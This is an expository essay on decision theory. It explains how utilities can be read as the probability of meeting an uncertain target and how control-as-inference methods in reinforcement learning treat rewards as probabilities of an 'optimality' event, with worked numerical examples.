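# Utility as the Probability of Reaching a Goal: Uncertain Targets and Optimality Events

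## Background: how a utility can be written as a probability

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard answer combines probabilities, which describe how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, with utilities, which describe how much the agent values each outcome. Two research traditions write utilities as probabilities too. Target-based decision analysis, which grew out of advising businesses and public bodies, treats the utility of an outcome as the chance that it meets a target the agent is unsure of. Control as inference, which comes from machine learning and robotics, turns rewards into the probability of an event called "optimality" and plans by computing which actions are likely given that the event happens. Both build on older facts about how to measure utility.

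### Utility and its scale

A utility function assigns each outcome x a number, U(x), that represents how much an agent values it. The idea arose from gambling. As the economist Machina (1990) recounts in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat assumed that a gamble is as attractive as its expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli described a game that challenges this rule. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds fifty cents to the expected value, and the game has no maximum length, so the expected value is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently suggested that this is because a gain of $2,000 need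 not be worth twice as much to a person as a gain of $1,000. In Machina's example, someone with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would value the game at about $9.

Expected utility replaced expected value. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For example, an act that leads to x with probability 0.3 and to y with probability 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.3 U(x) + 0.7 U(y).

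Such averages make sense only if U captures the relative distances between outcomes as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two even gambles, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the preference reverses.

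We can still choose the zero and unit of the utility scale freely. If we multiply every utility by a positive number a and then add any number b, the expected utility of each act becomes a times its old value plus b. The acts keep their order, so the old and new utilities describe the same preferences.

This freedom lets us rescale a bounded utility, one with a lowest and a highest value, to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the lowest value from each utility and dividing by the distance between the lowest and the highest turns utilities of 1, 4 and 5 into 0, 3/4 and 1. A utility with no highest value, such as the logarithm of wealth, fits on this scale only if we restrict the range of outcomes. For money, Machina mentions the usual approach of setting U(0) = 0 and U(M) = 1 for some large sum M.

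### When expected utility is the probability of an event

Suppose that an agent cares only about whether a certain event happens, such as passing an exam. Call it the success event, S, and let utility be 1 for every outcome in which S happens and 0 for every other. An act that brings about S with probability 0.7 then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. In general,

E[U] = 1 × P(S) + 0 × (1 − P(S)) = P(S).

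For this agent, maximising expected utility and maximising the chance of success are the same thing.

On a scale of money or sales, a utility of this kind is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold. Abbas and Matheson point out in *Utility - Probability Duality* that it is common in practice, since an executive who tells a manager to hit a performance target is in effect asking the manager to act on a step utility.

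A step utility gives a near miss and a disaster the same value, so it can be a poor summary of what someone wants. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Planning Under Uncertainty*, warns that maximising the probability of achieving a goal may not be sensible. In its example, an agent whose goal is to avoid injury in a car accident would never get into a car, walk along a sidewalk or go down to the ground floor of a building. These choices do maximise the probability of success, but the success event leaves out everything else that makes life worth living.

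Most utilities have more than two levels. An outcome with a utility of 3/4 is neither a success nor a failure, so expected utility no longer seems to equal the probability of an event. The usual method of measuring utility solves much of this problem.

### The standard gamble

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring utility with lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam with probability 1 − p. The traveller prefers the lottery when p = 1 and Bangkok when p = 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

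This procedure, called the standard gamble, defines U(x) as the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.

When the outcomes are amounts of money, an agent's utilities show its attitude to risk. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent who would give up a sure $500,000 only for more than a 73% chance of $1,000,000 and otherwise nothing. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $1,000,000 has a utility of 1, then $500,000 has a utility of about 0.73 for this agent. It would be 0.5 for someone who cared only about the average payoff.

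It takes some further assumptions to show that an agent should average these numbers. The textbook sets out six axioms, which include the requirements that the agent can compare any two outcomes and that preferences do not run in circles. The other four do most of the work:

- Continuity: for any outcome between the best and the worst, there is a chance p at which the agent is indifferent.
- Substitutability: replacing a prize in a lottery with something at least as good never makes the lottery worse, so the agent can swap equally good prizes freely.
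- Decomposability: a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries is as good as a single lottery with the same final chances.
- Monotonicity: the agent prefers a larger chance of the better of two outcomes.

A prize draw might give the traveller Bangkok with chance 1/2, Cardiff with chance 1/4 and Amsterdam with chance 1/4. Substitutability lets the traveller replace Bangkok with the equally good lottery that gives Cardiff with chance 3/4. By decomposability, only the final chances matter, and the final chance of Cardiff is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 = 5/8. The expected utility of the original draw is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0, which is also 5/8. The same steps reduce any lottery to a single chance at the best outcome, and by monotonicity the agent wants that chance to be as large as possible. Abbas and Matheson use this fact to interpret expected utility as the probability of the best outcome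 in an equivalent lottery with two outcomes.

An agent who obeys the axioms can therefore always describe its choices as maximising a probability, but whether any event in the world has that probability remains unsettled.

### Why analysts spoke of a "preference probability"

Decision analysts noticed long ago that utilities resemble probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) report in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* that John Pratt, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer equated utility with an "indifference probability". Robert Behn and James Vaupel, and separately Ronald Howard, used the term "preference probability". Behn, Vaupel and Howard noted that preference probabilities can be manipulated much like ordinary probabilities, but they distinguished the two because no potentially observable event corresponds to a preference probability.

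The traveller's 3/4 measures how the traveller feels about three cities. Nobody needs to run the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and its result would not show that 3/4 was too high or too low. By contrast, a weather forecaster who gives a 3/4 chance of rain on many days can check that figure by counting how often it rained.

An outcome's value also depends on which outcomes are at the ends of the scale. Suppose the traveller must also consider a fourth possibility, staying at home, which is as far below Amsterdam as Amsterdam is below Cardiff. Home takes the value 0, Amsterdam moves up to 1/2, and Bangkok moves from 3/4 to 7/8, although the traveller thinks no better of Bangkok than before. In an ordinary probability, 0 and 1 are fixed, since they stand for impossibility and certainty. Because the ends of a utility scale are each traveller's own worst and best outcomes, two travellers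 who both put Bangkok at 3/4 need not care equally about going there. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of one traveller for whom Cardiff is a dream come true and another for whom it is the best of a bad lot.

This caution reflects the separation of beliefs from preferences in most of decision theory. *Planning Under Uncertainty* says that a decision depends on what the agent can do, what it believes and what it prefers. Observation changes the agent's beliefs, but its preferences are a separate input, which the designer of an artificial agent has to specify. Abbas and Matheson keep the two separate even though their mathematics allows utility functions and probability distributions to be interchanged. *Preferences and Utility* suggests measuring utility from 0 to 100 so that nobody mistakes it for a probability.

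### Policies, returns and conditioning

Control as inference deals with agents that act many times in a row. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. At a certain fork, for example, a courier's policy might be to take the main road or the back road with probability 0.5 each. A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the return is the total reward over a sequence of states and actions. If the courier's trip takes three steps and each has a reward of −1, the return is −3.

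The remaining terms concern learning from an observation. Suppose a customer does not know which of two roads the courier took and gives each a prior probability, the probability before any evidence, of 0.5. Parcels arrive on time with probability 0.9 by the main road and 0.3 by the back road. Once the parcel has arrived on time, these two numbers are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the observed event under each hypothesis. To condition on the on-time arrival, the customer multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.45 and 0.15, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The posterior probability, the probability after conditioning, is 0.75 for the main road and 0.25 for the back road.

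KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the average of ln(p/q) over all possibilities, weighted by p, where p is a possibility's probability under the first distribution and q is its probability under the second. For the customer's posterior measured against the prior, this gives 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13. The divergence would be 0 if the evidence had changed nothing, and about 0.69 if it had made the customer certain of one road. Measuring the prior against the posterior gives a different result, about 0.14.

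### Two recipes and a choice

The target-based recipe is

U(x) = P(T ≤ x),

where T is an uncertain target, a threshold that the agent wants to meet but does not know exactly. If a firm thinks there is a 3/4 chance that its customers require a battery life of ten hours or less, a ten-hour battery has a utility of 3/4. When the agent knows that the threshold is t, the recipe gives back the step utility, and the expected utility of an act with uncertain outcome X is P(X ≥ t).

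The recipe in control as inference is

P(O = 1) = exp(reward/α),

where O is the optimality variable, a yes-or-no variable that the modeller adds to a model of the agent and its surroundings, and α is a positive number called the temperature. Rewards must be zero or less, or the formula would give probabilities above 1. With α = 1, rewards of 0, −1 and −4 become probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.02. A lower temperature punishes shortfalls harder: with α = 0.5, a reward of −1 becomes 0.14.

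Exponentiating rewards changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, as well as the zero and the unit. With α = 1, a fall in reward from 0 to −1 lowers the probability by 0.63, while a fall from −1 to −4, three times as large, lowers it by only 0.35. An agent that maximises the average of the exponentiated rewards can therefore choose differently from one that maximises the average reward.

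Suppose an agent must choose between a sure return of −1 and a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.4 and −4 with probability 0.6. The expected returns are −1 and −2.4, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the sure option. If we assign utility 0 to a return of −4 and utility 1 to a return of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4 for every agent that prefers higher returns. The choice then depends on the agent's utility for −1, which the standard gamble measures. The agent should gamble if that utility is below 0.4. If utility is linear in return, it is 0.75, so the agent should take the sure option.

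Target-based analysts interpret that number as the agent's actual probability that a return of −1 will be good enough. In control as inference, the agent assumes that the optimality event has occurred and works out which course of action is then most probable. Critics object that the agent was never uncertain about any such event, and that an exponentiated reward is not a belief just because it is called a probability.

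## The target view: utility is the chance of meeting an uncertain target

People and firms are often unsure what will be good enough. Bordley and LiCalzi note that government contractors often have exact specifications to meet, while commercial firms can only estimate what their customers will require. Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti (2015), in *A Target-Oriented Approach*, describe someone saving for retirement who knows where she wants to live and what living there costs today. From this she forecasts the sum t she will need. If she were certain of the forecast, she would choose the investment whose final value X is most likely to reach t. But the cost of living may change, so she treats the sum as an uncertain target T and chooses the investment with the highest P(X ≥ T).

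The idea has several forerunners. Bordley and colleagues recount that the insurance economist Karl Borch showed in 1968 that choosing the insurance prospect with the highest probability of survival is equivalent to maximising an expected utility. In another paper, *Economic Objectives and Decision Problems* (1968), Borch considered a decision maker who faces risks that unfold over time and wants to minimise the probability of ruin. In 1973, M. H. Berhold used statistical distribution functions as convenient formulas for utility functions, and in 1988 Charles Manski studied agents who maximise the chance of meeting a target they know. Castagnoli and Li Calzi, in *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996), made the target uncertain and proved that the resulting rule ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does.

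### The equivalence, step by step

The cumulative distribution function of a random quantity T gives, for each number x, the probability that T is at most x. It never falls as x rises, and it climbs from 0 to 1. A bounded utility that never falls as x rises has the same form once we rescale it to run from 0 to 1. (If it jumps at some x, it must take the higher value there, as a distribution function does.)

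We can use a random pointer to construct a T with this distribution. Suppose the pointer stops at a number w between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, independently of everything that affects the agent's outcomes. Let T be the lowest outcome whose utility is at least w. Then T ≤ x exactly when w ≤ U(x), which has probability U(x).

Now take an act with uncertain outcome X, and suppose for simplicity that X has finitely many possible values. The act meets the target if X takes some value x and T is no higher than x, so

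P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x and T ≤ x)
= Σ P(X = x) P(T ≤ x)
= Σ P(X = x) U(x) = E[U(X)].

The second line uses independence, which means that learning X gives no information about T. For continuous outcomes, integrals replace the sums. The argument also works in reverse. If an agent starts with a target independent of every available act, we can define U(x) as P(T ≤ x), and the agent ranks acts by the expected value of that U.

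Requiring utility to be bounded is a fairly mild restriction. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty already imply a bounded utility. Unbounded utility formulas still need a restricted range of outcomes. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare using such formulas to a shortcut in Bayesian statistics, where a prior with infinite total weight stands in for a proper prior on a limited range.

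In the earlier choice between a sure return of −1 and a gamble on 0 or −4, the linear utility gave the sure return 0.75 and the gamble 0.4. These values are the chances of meeting a target that the agent thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere between −4 and 0. A return of −1 meets three quarters of those targets, while the gamble succeeds only when it pays 0.

### What the axioms leave open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern lotteries whose probabilities the agent already knows. Savage's axioms, published in 1954, concern acts whose outcomes depend on uncertain states of the world, and they yield both the agent's probabilities and a function U on outcomes. Both theorems show that the agent ranks options by a probability-weighted sum of U. Calling U a utility is an interpretation added afterwards. Bordley and LiCalzi restate Savage's theorem with U as the distribution of an uncertain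 target, without adding an axiom. In *A Language for the Construction of Preferences Under Uncertainty*, LiCalzi (1999) describes maximizing expected utility and maximizing the chance of meeting the target as two readings of one rule, which weights each outcome x by a number W(x).

We therefore cannot tell from an agent's choices among the available acts whether the agent is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an independent target. Arguments that rational agents should obey the axioms support both procedures equally, and experiments in which people break the axioms count equally against both.

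The proof constructs the target from an imaginary pointer, so the equivalence does not show that the agent has a target in mind. The same construction would work for the traveller choosing among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. This matters for the old objection that no potentially observable event corresponds to a "preference probability". Bordley and LiCalzi reply that once an analyst has introduced the target, the event is that x meets it. This reply works well for the retirement saver, who will eventually find out whether her money covers her costs. It works for the traveller only if something other than the pointer determines whether Bangkok was good enough.

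Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things the target might be: the uncertain value of walking away from the decision and doing something else; a threshold of ruin the agent knows only imperfectly; or a fair standard, the sort of prize that someone in the agent's position can expect from the lotteries open to them. They concede that none is completely convincing, though they find them more illuminating than the usual accounts of what a utility number measures.

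Their best evidence for that is a puzzle about utility itself. Why should the same function be a mere ordering of sure outcomes and a measuring scale for lotteries? On the target view, checking whether an outcome meets the target takes only an ordering, since one has to know which of the two is better and nothing more. The probability of that event is a number on a fixed scale. Differences in utility acquire a meaning too, because

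U(y) − U(x) = P(x < T ≤ y).

If a rise from 2 to 3 adds twice as much utility as a rise from 3 to 4, the target is twice as likely to lie between 2 and 3 as between 3 and 4.

### From the target's density to risk attitude

A probability density measures how concentrated probability is around each value. The density of T at x is the slope of U at x, so the shape of the density determines the agent's attitude to risk. If the density falls as x rises, each further unit of outcome adds less utility than the one before, and the agent is risk averse, meaning it prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same average. The agent is risk seeking if the density rises and risk neutral if the density is flat.

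The table evaluates the sure return of −1 under three target densities on the range from −4 to 0. The first alternative is the earlier gamble, which succeeds with probability 0.4. The second pays 0 with probability 0.75 and −4 otherwise, so its average is also −1. It succeeds with probability 0.75 under all three densities.

| Density of the target | U(x) | Chance that −1 succeeds | Against the 0.4 gamble | Against the 0.75 gamble |
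|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 1 − (x/4)² | 0.94 | Sure return | Sure return |
| Flat | (x + 4)/4 | 0.75 | Sure return | Indifferent |
| Steeply rising | ((x + 4)/4)⁴ | 0.32 | Gamble | Gamble |

In the last row the agent thinks the target is probably above −1. A return of −1 would then probably miss it, and missing by one unit is no better than missing by three. In the first row the target is probably low, so a moderate return is likely to be enough and a gamble would risk falling short. Castagnoli and Li Calzi say such an agent has a pessimistic benchmark and believes in Murphy's Law. The pessimism is about the imaginary rival lottery, and the agent can be quite confident of success because a low benchmark is easy to beat.

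A density with a single peak gives an S-shaped utility, which steepens up to the peak and flattens beyond it, so the agent takes gambles below the peak and avoids them above it. Suppose the density rises linearly from −4 to a peak at −2, then falls linearly to 0. A sure −1 succeeds with probability 0.875, and the agent prefers it to a gamble with the same average. A sure −3 succeeds with probability only 0.125. The agent would rather take a gamble that also averages −3 but pays 0 a quarter of the time, because it succeeds with probability 0.25. Bordley and colleagues obtain this S-shaped pattern from a normal (bell-shaped) target, and risk aversion throughout from an exponential one. They recommend a family of skewed bell curves with one adjustable parameter, which covers both patterns and many between.

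The target view explains risk aversion, while the usual theory only describes it. Saying that someone is risk averse because their utility curve bends downwards just restates the fact that they avoid gambles. On the target view, they avoid gambles because they expect a modest amount to be enough, an explanation that could turn out to be false.

### What analysts hope to gain

The first promised gain is in measuring preferences. Bordley and LiCalzi would have the agent draw the density of the target instead of answering a series of standard gambles, and then obtain U by adding up the area under the curve. LiCalzi argues that this is easier to explain and use, because the agent needs to understand probabilities but not cardinal utilities, which are utilities whose differences are meaningful. This is plausible, but he offers no trial comparing the two methods. The curve that the agent draws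 is also what economists call marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit. The retirement saver can base her drawing on rents and medical costs, but someone asked to draw a target for lottery winnings has no such facts and may rely on their feelings about money instead.

The target view might also help groups make decisions. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine an executive board discussing the lowest acceptable pre-tax profit. One member puts it between 8% and 12%, another between 9% and 11%, and a third between 10% and 14%. If they are all trying to estimate a single target for the firm, their different utility functions are different opinions about that target, and they can exchange evidence and pool their probabilities. If each member has a personal target, pooling makes no sense, but the group might maximise the chance of satisfying everyone. With independent targets, an outcome that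 satisfies each of two members with probability 0.8 satisfies both with probability 0.64, and at least one with probability 0.96. Utility functions as ordinarily written don't show which of the two situations the group is in. Choosing between satisfying everyone and satisfying at least one member is still a question of fairness, which probability theory cannot settle.

The same paper applies the idea to preferences over time. Today's utility function describes uncertainty about today's target, and people are usually less sure what they will need in ten years. If today's target is normally distributed with variance v₀, and its centre shifts each year by a random amount with variance σ², then the target t years ahead has variance v₀ + tσ² as seen from today. The S-curve flattens as t grows, so the agent should expect to be less cautious above the centre and less inclined to gamble below it.

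The most practical proposal concerns delegation. An executive who gives a manager a fixed target may get the wrong project. Suppose outcomes range from $0 to $10 million and the executive is risk averse, with utility 1 − (1 − x/10)², where x is the outcome in millions. Project A is equally likely to pay any amount in that range and has an expected utility of 0.67. Project B pays between $3.4 million and $3.6 million and has an expected utility of 0.58. A manager told to reach $3.33 million would choose B, which is certain to reach it, although the executive prefers A.

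Abbas and Matheson propose giving each project its own target, the aspiration equivalent. This is the level x̂ at which

P(X ≥ x̂) = E[U(X)].

The target for project A is 3.33, because A has a 0.67 chance of paying at least that much. The target for project B is about 3.48, which B has a 0.58 chance of reaching. A manager who wants the best chance of hitting the chosen project's target now picks A. In *Normative target-based decision making* (2005), Abbas and Matheson call this a win-win situation for the executive and the manager.

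Other ways of setting a target for each project do worse. If every target is the level its project has a 90% chance of reaching, all projects look equally good. Using each project's certain equivalent, the sure amount the executive values as much as the project, fails too. A project that pays very close to 9 has only about an even chance of beating its certain equivalent, while A has a 0.58 chance of beating its own, which is 4.23. So the manager would choose A, even though the other project is almost sure to pay more than twice A's certain equivalent.

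Abbas and Matheson also use the method to revise targets. In their example, a manager has an 85% chance of reaching $3 million in revenue, then discovers an alternative that makes reaching it almost certain. Keeping the firm's attitude to risk constant, they raise the target to $4.1 million, which the manager has a 95% chance of reaching. The method assumes that the executive trusts the manager's probabilities, but a manager who can bias the forecast has an incentive to make it more pessimistic, because that lowers the target. The executive must also know the firm's utility function, so the method helps an organisation that runs on targets apply a utility function but doesn't remove the need for one.

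### Targets that depend on the state of the world

So far the target has been independent of the outcomes. Without independence, expected utility and the chance of meeting the target can rank options differently. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. Fund A pays 5 in a boom and 2 in a slump, and fund B pays 2 in a boom and 5 in a slump, so they have the same expected utility. An investor wants to meet a benchmark that is 4 in a boom and 1 in a slump. Fund A meets it in both states, but fund B falls short in a boom, so it succeeds only half the time.

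Yet each fund is equally likely to pay 5 or 2, so a utility function that depends only on the payoff gives both the same expected utility. If the benchmark were still equally likely to be 4 or 1 but were independent of the economy, a payoff of 5 would always succeed and a payoff of 2 would succeed half the time. Both funds would then have a success probability of 0.75.

When the target depends on the payoffs, an option with a worse distribution of payoffs can be more likely to meet it. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) gives an example with five independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The target is the lower of the first two draws. One option pays the higher of those two, so it always meets the target. The other pays the highest of the remaining three, which gives it a better chance of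 exceeding any fixed level. But it misses the target when the first two draws are the two highest of the five, which happens one time in ten. An agent that maximises the chance of success picks the first option, but no agent with a fixed increasing utility of payoffs would prefer it.

These choices need not be foolish. A 5% return means less when prices are rising by 10% than when they are stable, and a list of payoffs in dollars omits that. Decision theorists handle such cases with state-dependent utility, which values the same payoff differently in different states. Bordley and LiCalzi think that targets are easier to work with. The agent estimates the probability of high and of low inflation, sets a target for each, and works out an investment's chance of success in each case:

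P(X ≥ T) = P(high) P(X ≥ T_high | high) + P(low) P(X ≥ T_low | low).

Sometimes a change of units makes the target independent of the returns again. Adjusting both for inflation, for example, may remove the only link between them. In the fund example, subtracting the benchmark makes A's payoffs 1 and 1, B's payoffs −2 and 4, and the target 0 in both states.

Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, worked out which preferences have a benchmark of this more general kind. They imagine Julia, whose investments depend on the business cycle and whose needs at retirement depend on her health and the age of her descendants. The events behind the benchmark must be distinct from those behind the investments, but the two sets may be correlated. With finitely many states, of which at least three matter to the agent, a benchmark exists exactly when the agent's preferences meet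 these conditions:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences do not run in circles.
- A better outcome in any state that matters makes an act better.
- Small changes in outcomes never cause sudden reversals of preference.
- Savage's sure-thing principle holds: if two acts agree in some states, their ranking does not depend on what they pay there.

When only two states matter, the theorem requires a further condition. The fund example illustrates the idea, but the theorem does not cover it because the example has two states and benchmarks that jump.

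An independent benchmark requires replacing the sure-thing principle with a stronger condition, tradeoff consistency. Roughly, if two improvements are equally valuable in one state, they must be equally valuable in every state. The fund investor's preferences violate this condition. In a boom, a rise from 2 to 5 crosses the benchmark but a rise from 0 to 1 does not. In a slump, only the rise from 0 to 1 crosses it.

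Castagnoli and LiCalzi also prove that the probability measure in their theorem is unique, given the convention that in every state the best outcome is certain to beat the benchmark and the worst has no chance. Because the uniqueness depends on this convention, the measure that fits an agent's choices need not match its beliefs about the states. Suppose an agent thinks that three states are equally likely, but moving from the worst outcome to the best adds twice as much utility in the third state as in each of the others. The theorem then gives the states probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Those numbers predict the agent's choices perfectly, but they mix how likely a state is with how much the agent cares about it. Setting a target for each state avoids this only if success matters equally in all of them.

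### Outcomes with several attributes

Many outcomes differ in more than one respect, as houses do in price, location and facilities. Castagnoli and Li Calzi extend a weak form of the equivalence to prizes of any kind, provided that the agent can rank them all. The target becomes a random prize, and an outcome succeeds if the agent likes it at least as much as that prize. But to use this form, an analyst must already know how the agent trades location against price, which the target was supposed to help find out.

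A separate target for each attribute would be more useful. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares this to reliability engineering. A system in series works only if every component works, like a house that has to meet all its targets, while a system in parallel works if at least one component does. Bordley and LiCalzi combine the two in an event tree, where a house is worthwhile if the price is reasonable or if location and facilities are both satisfactory.

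An agent with a target-oriented utility cares only about whether each attribute meets its target, as Tsetlin and Winkler explain in *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets* (2007). In *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (2006), they found that some utilities over several attributes do not have the form of a cumulative distribution, and some do not have any target-oriented form, although several well-known classes do.

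A rescue service shows how the form can fail. Its utility is 0 if it lacks a boat or a crew, and 0.6 with one of each. Adding either a second boat, which guards against breakdowns, or a second crew, which guards against exhaustion, raises the utility to 0.9. With two of each, it is 1.

We can test for a target form by comparing the value of adding a boat and a crew together with the sum of their separate values. If there are no boats or crews yet, the pair adds 0.6 and each alone adds 0, so the difference is 0.6 and they are complements. If there is already one of each, the pair adds 0.4 and each alone adds 0.3, so the difference is −0.2 and they are substitutes.

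Targets cannot reproduce this change. Let the agent assign value u₁ to meeting only the boat target, u₂ to meeting only the crew target, 1 to meeting both and 0 to meeting neither. Averaging over the uncertain targets gives

U(x, y) = u₁ P(T₁ ≤ x) + u₂ P(T₂ ≤ y) + (1 − u₁ − u₂) P(T₁ ≤ x and T₂ ≤ y).

The first two terms cancel out of the comparison, leaving (1 − u₁ − u₂) times the probability that both targets lie within the step from the lower to the higher numbers. Since a probability is never negative, the difference can't be positive in one place and negative in another. For the rescue service it is, so no pair of targets fits, even if the targets are correlated.

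### When an act moves the target

Targets can also respond to the agent's own situation, because people adjust their expectations to their prospects. This adjustment makes no difference if the agent begins with an independent target T* and moves it a fraction a of the way towards the outcome X, with a less than 1. The new target is T = aX + (1 − a)T*, so the condition X ≥ T becomes (1 − a)X ≥ (1 − a)T*, which simplifies to X ≥ T*. Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that the analyst can use the original target.

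The result changes if the target depends on the whole lottery. An agent whose target is always the lottery's average payoff would be indifferent between a sure $1 and a sure $100, since each is certain to equal its own average. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call the general case unmanageable without further assumptions. They suggest assuming that when a lottery changes slightly, the target's distribution changes less than the lottery does. This assumption leads to Mark Machina's generalised expected utility theory, in which a single utility function describes the agent's choices only approximately, among lotteries that are close together. LiCalzi uses targets that shift with the available options to account for some puzzling choices in experiments.

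An act may also change the target directly. Suppose the target is again uniform between −4 and 0, so that an act with a sure return of −1 succeeds with probability 0.75. A second act returns only −2 but lowers the range of possible targets to between −6 and −2, so it is certain to succeed. An agent that maximises P(X ≥ T) chooses the second act, while an agent with any fixed, strictly increasing utility of returns chooses the first. The equivalence theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the agent's choice does not affect the target's distribution.

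Whether the second act is sensible depends on what the target stands for. A fund manager who persuades clients to accept a lower benchmark improves the chance of success without earning them anything. If the clients want good returns, they should judge the manager by the original benchmark. The retirement saver who moves to a cheaper town also lowers her target, but she does need less money. An analyst can capture the difference by measuring her outcomes as wealth left after living costs, so that the move improves her outcome and leaves the target unchanged.

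## The inference view: planning is conditioning on success

Target-based analysts work forwards, from an act to its chance of success. An agent can also work backwards, by assuming success and asking which actions probably led to it. In the earlier example, the customer saw that a parcel had arrived on time and inferred that the courier had probably taken the main road. Before setting out, the courier can make the same inference by assuming that the parcel will arrive on time, and use the result as a plan.

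Attias (2003) made this into a general method in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*. The modeller gives every action a prior probability, specifies how actions change the state of the world, and computes the posterior over actions given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. The method was appealing because planners could use the many algorithms that statisticians and computer scientists already had for computing posteriors.

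Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, saw two faults in this method and developed a version that avoids both. The number of steps has to be fixed in advance, and the most probable sequence of actions need not have the highest expected reward.

### Reward as the chance of success at a random moment

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent maximises V, the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

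Toussaint and Storkey rescale rewards to run from 0 to 1 and treat each one as the probability of a success event, S. A task that goes on for ever would contain many such events, so they let it stop at a random step N and look for success only there. The chance of stopping at step n is (1 − γ)γⁿ, as if each step had a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. The chance of success is then

P(S) = Σ P(N = n) E[rₙ] = (1 − γ) Σ γⁿ E[rₙ] = (1 − γ)V.

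The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best chance of success also has the highest expected discounted reward.

For example, let γ be 0.9. One policy earns 0.5 at every step, and another earns nothing for the first two steps and 0.8 at every step after that. Their discounted totals are 5 and 6.48, and their chances of success are 0.5 and 0.648. The 0.648 is the 0.81 chance that the task outlasts the first two steps, multiplied by 0.8.

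Here the agent's preferences stay the same, even when luck affects the results of its actions, and only the method of finding a good policy changes. Toussaint and Storkey use expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between inferring what it cannot observe and adjusting a model to fit. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, and begins by choosing at random. Given success, the probability that it took the better action is 2/3. The algorithm makes this the new policy and conditions again, which raises the probability to 0.8, then 0.89, and closer to 1 with each further step. A faster variant chooses the best action immediately. With exact inference, this variant amounts to policy iteration, a planning algorithm that long predates the inference view.

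In a 100-by-100 maze, the inference planner used the maze model far less often than standard planners. Toussaint and Storkey attribute this to the known starting square, which let the planner skip squares that could not matter, and they acknowledge that similar shortcuts could speed up the standard planners. Their other demonstration is better evidence that planning can borrow algorithms from inference. They used a technique for tracking the state of a moving system to steer a point towards a target, in a setting where stronger pushes were less accurate. The resulting policy resembles a golfer's, with one hard shot followed by several small, precise ones.

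### Optimality at every step

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out a second version, which Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen, Marc Toussaint and Brian Ziebart had reached by different routes. It applies the exponential recipe given earlier to each step t separately:

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/α),

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the action. The agent plans by conditioning on Oₜ = 1 at every step.

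Suppose that chance plays no part, so that the agent's actions settle which states follow. Suppose also that all actions are equally likely in advance and all sequences have the same length. Every possible sequence τ then has the same prior, and its posterior is proportional to its likelihood:

P(τ | every Oₜ = 1) ∝ exp(r₁/α) × exp(r₂/α) × … = exp(R(τ)/α),

where R(τ) is the return. The sequence with the highest return is the most probable.

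The exponential is convenient because returns are sums, while the probability that several independent events all happen is a product. Apart from the choice of α, it is the only continuous function that turns sums into products. If a reward r instead gave a probability of 1 + r/10, two rewards of −1 would make a sequence optimal with probability 0.81. Rewards of 0 and −2 would give 0.8, although the returns are equal. *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning* describes a general correspondence of this kind, in which optimisation problems add costs, probabilistic models multiply factors, and a cost corresponds to a negative log probability.

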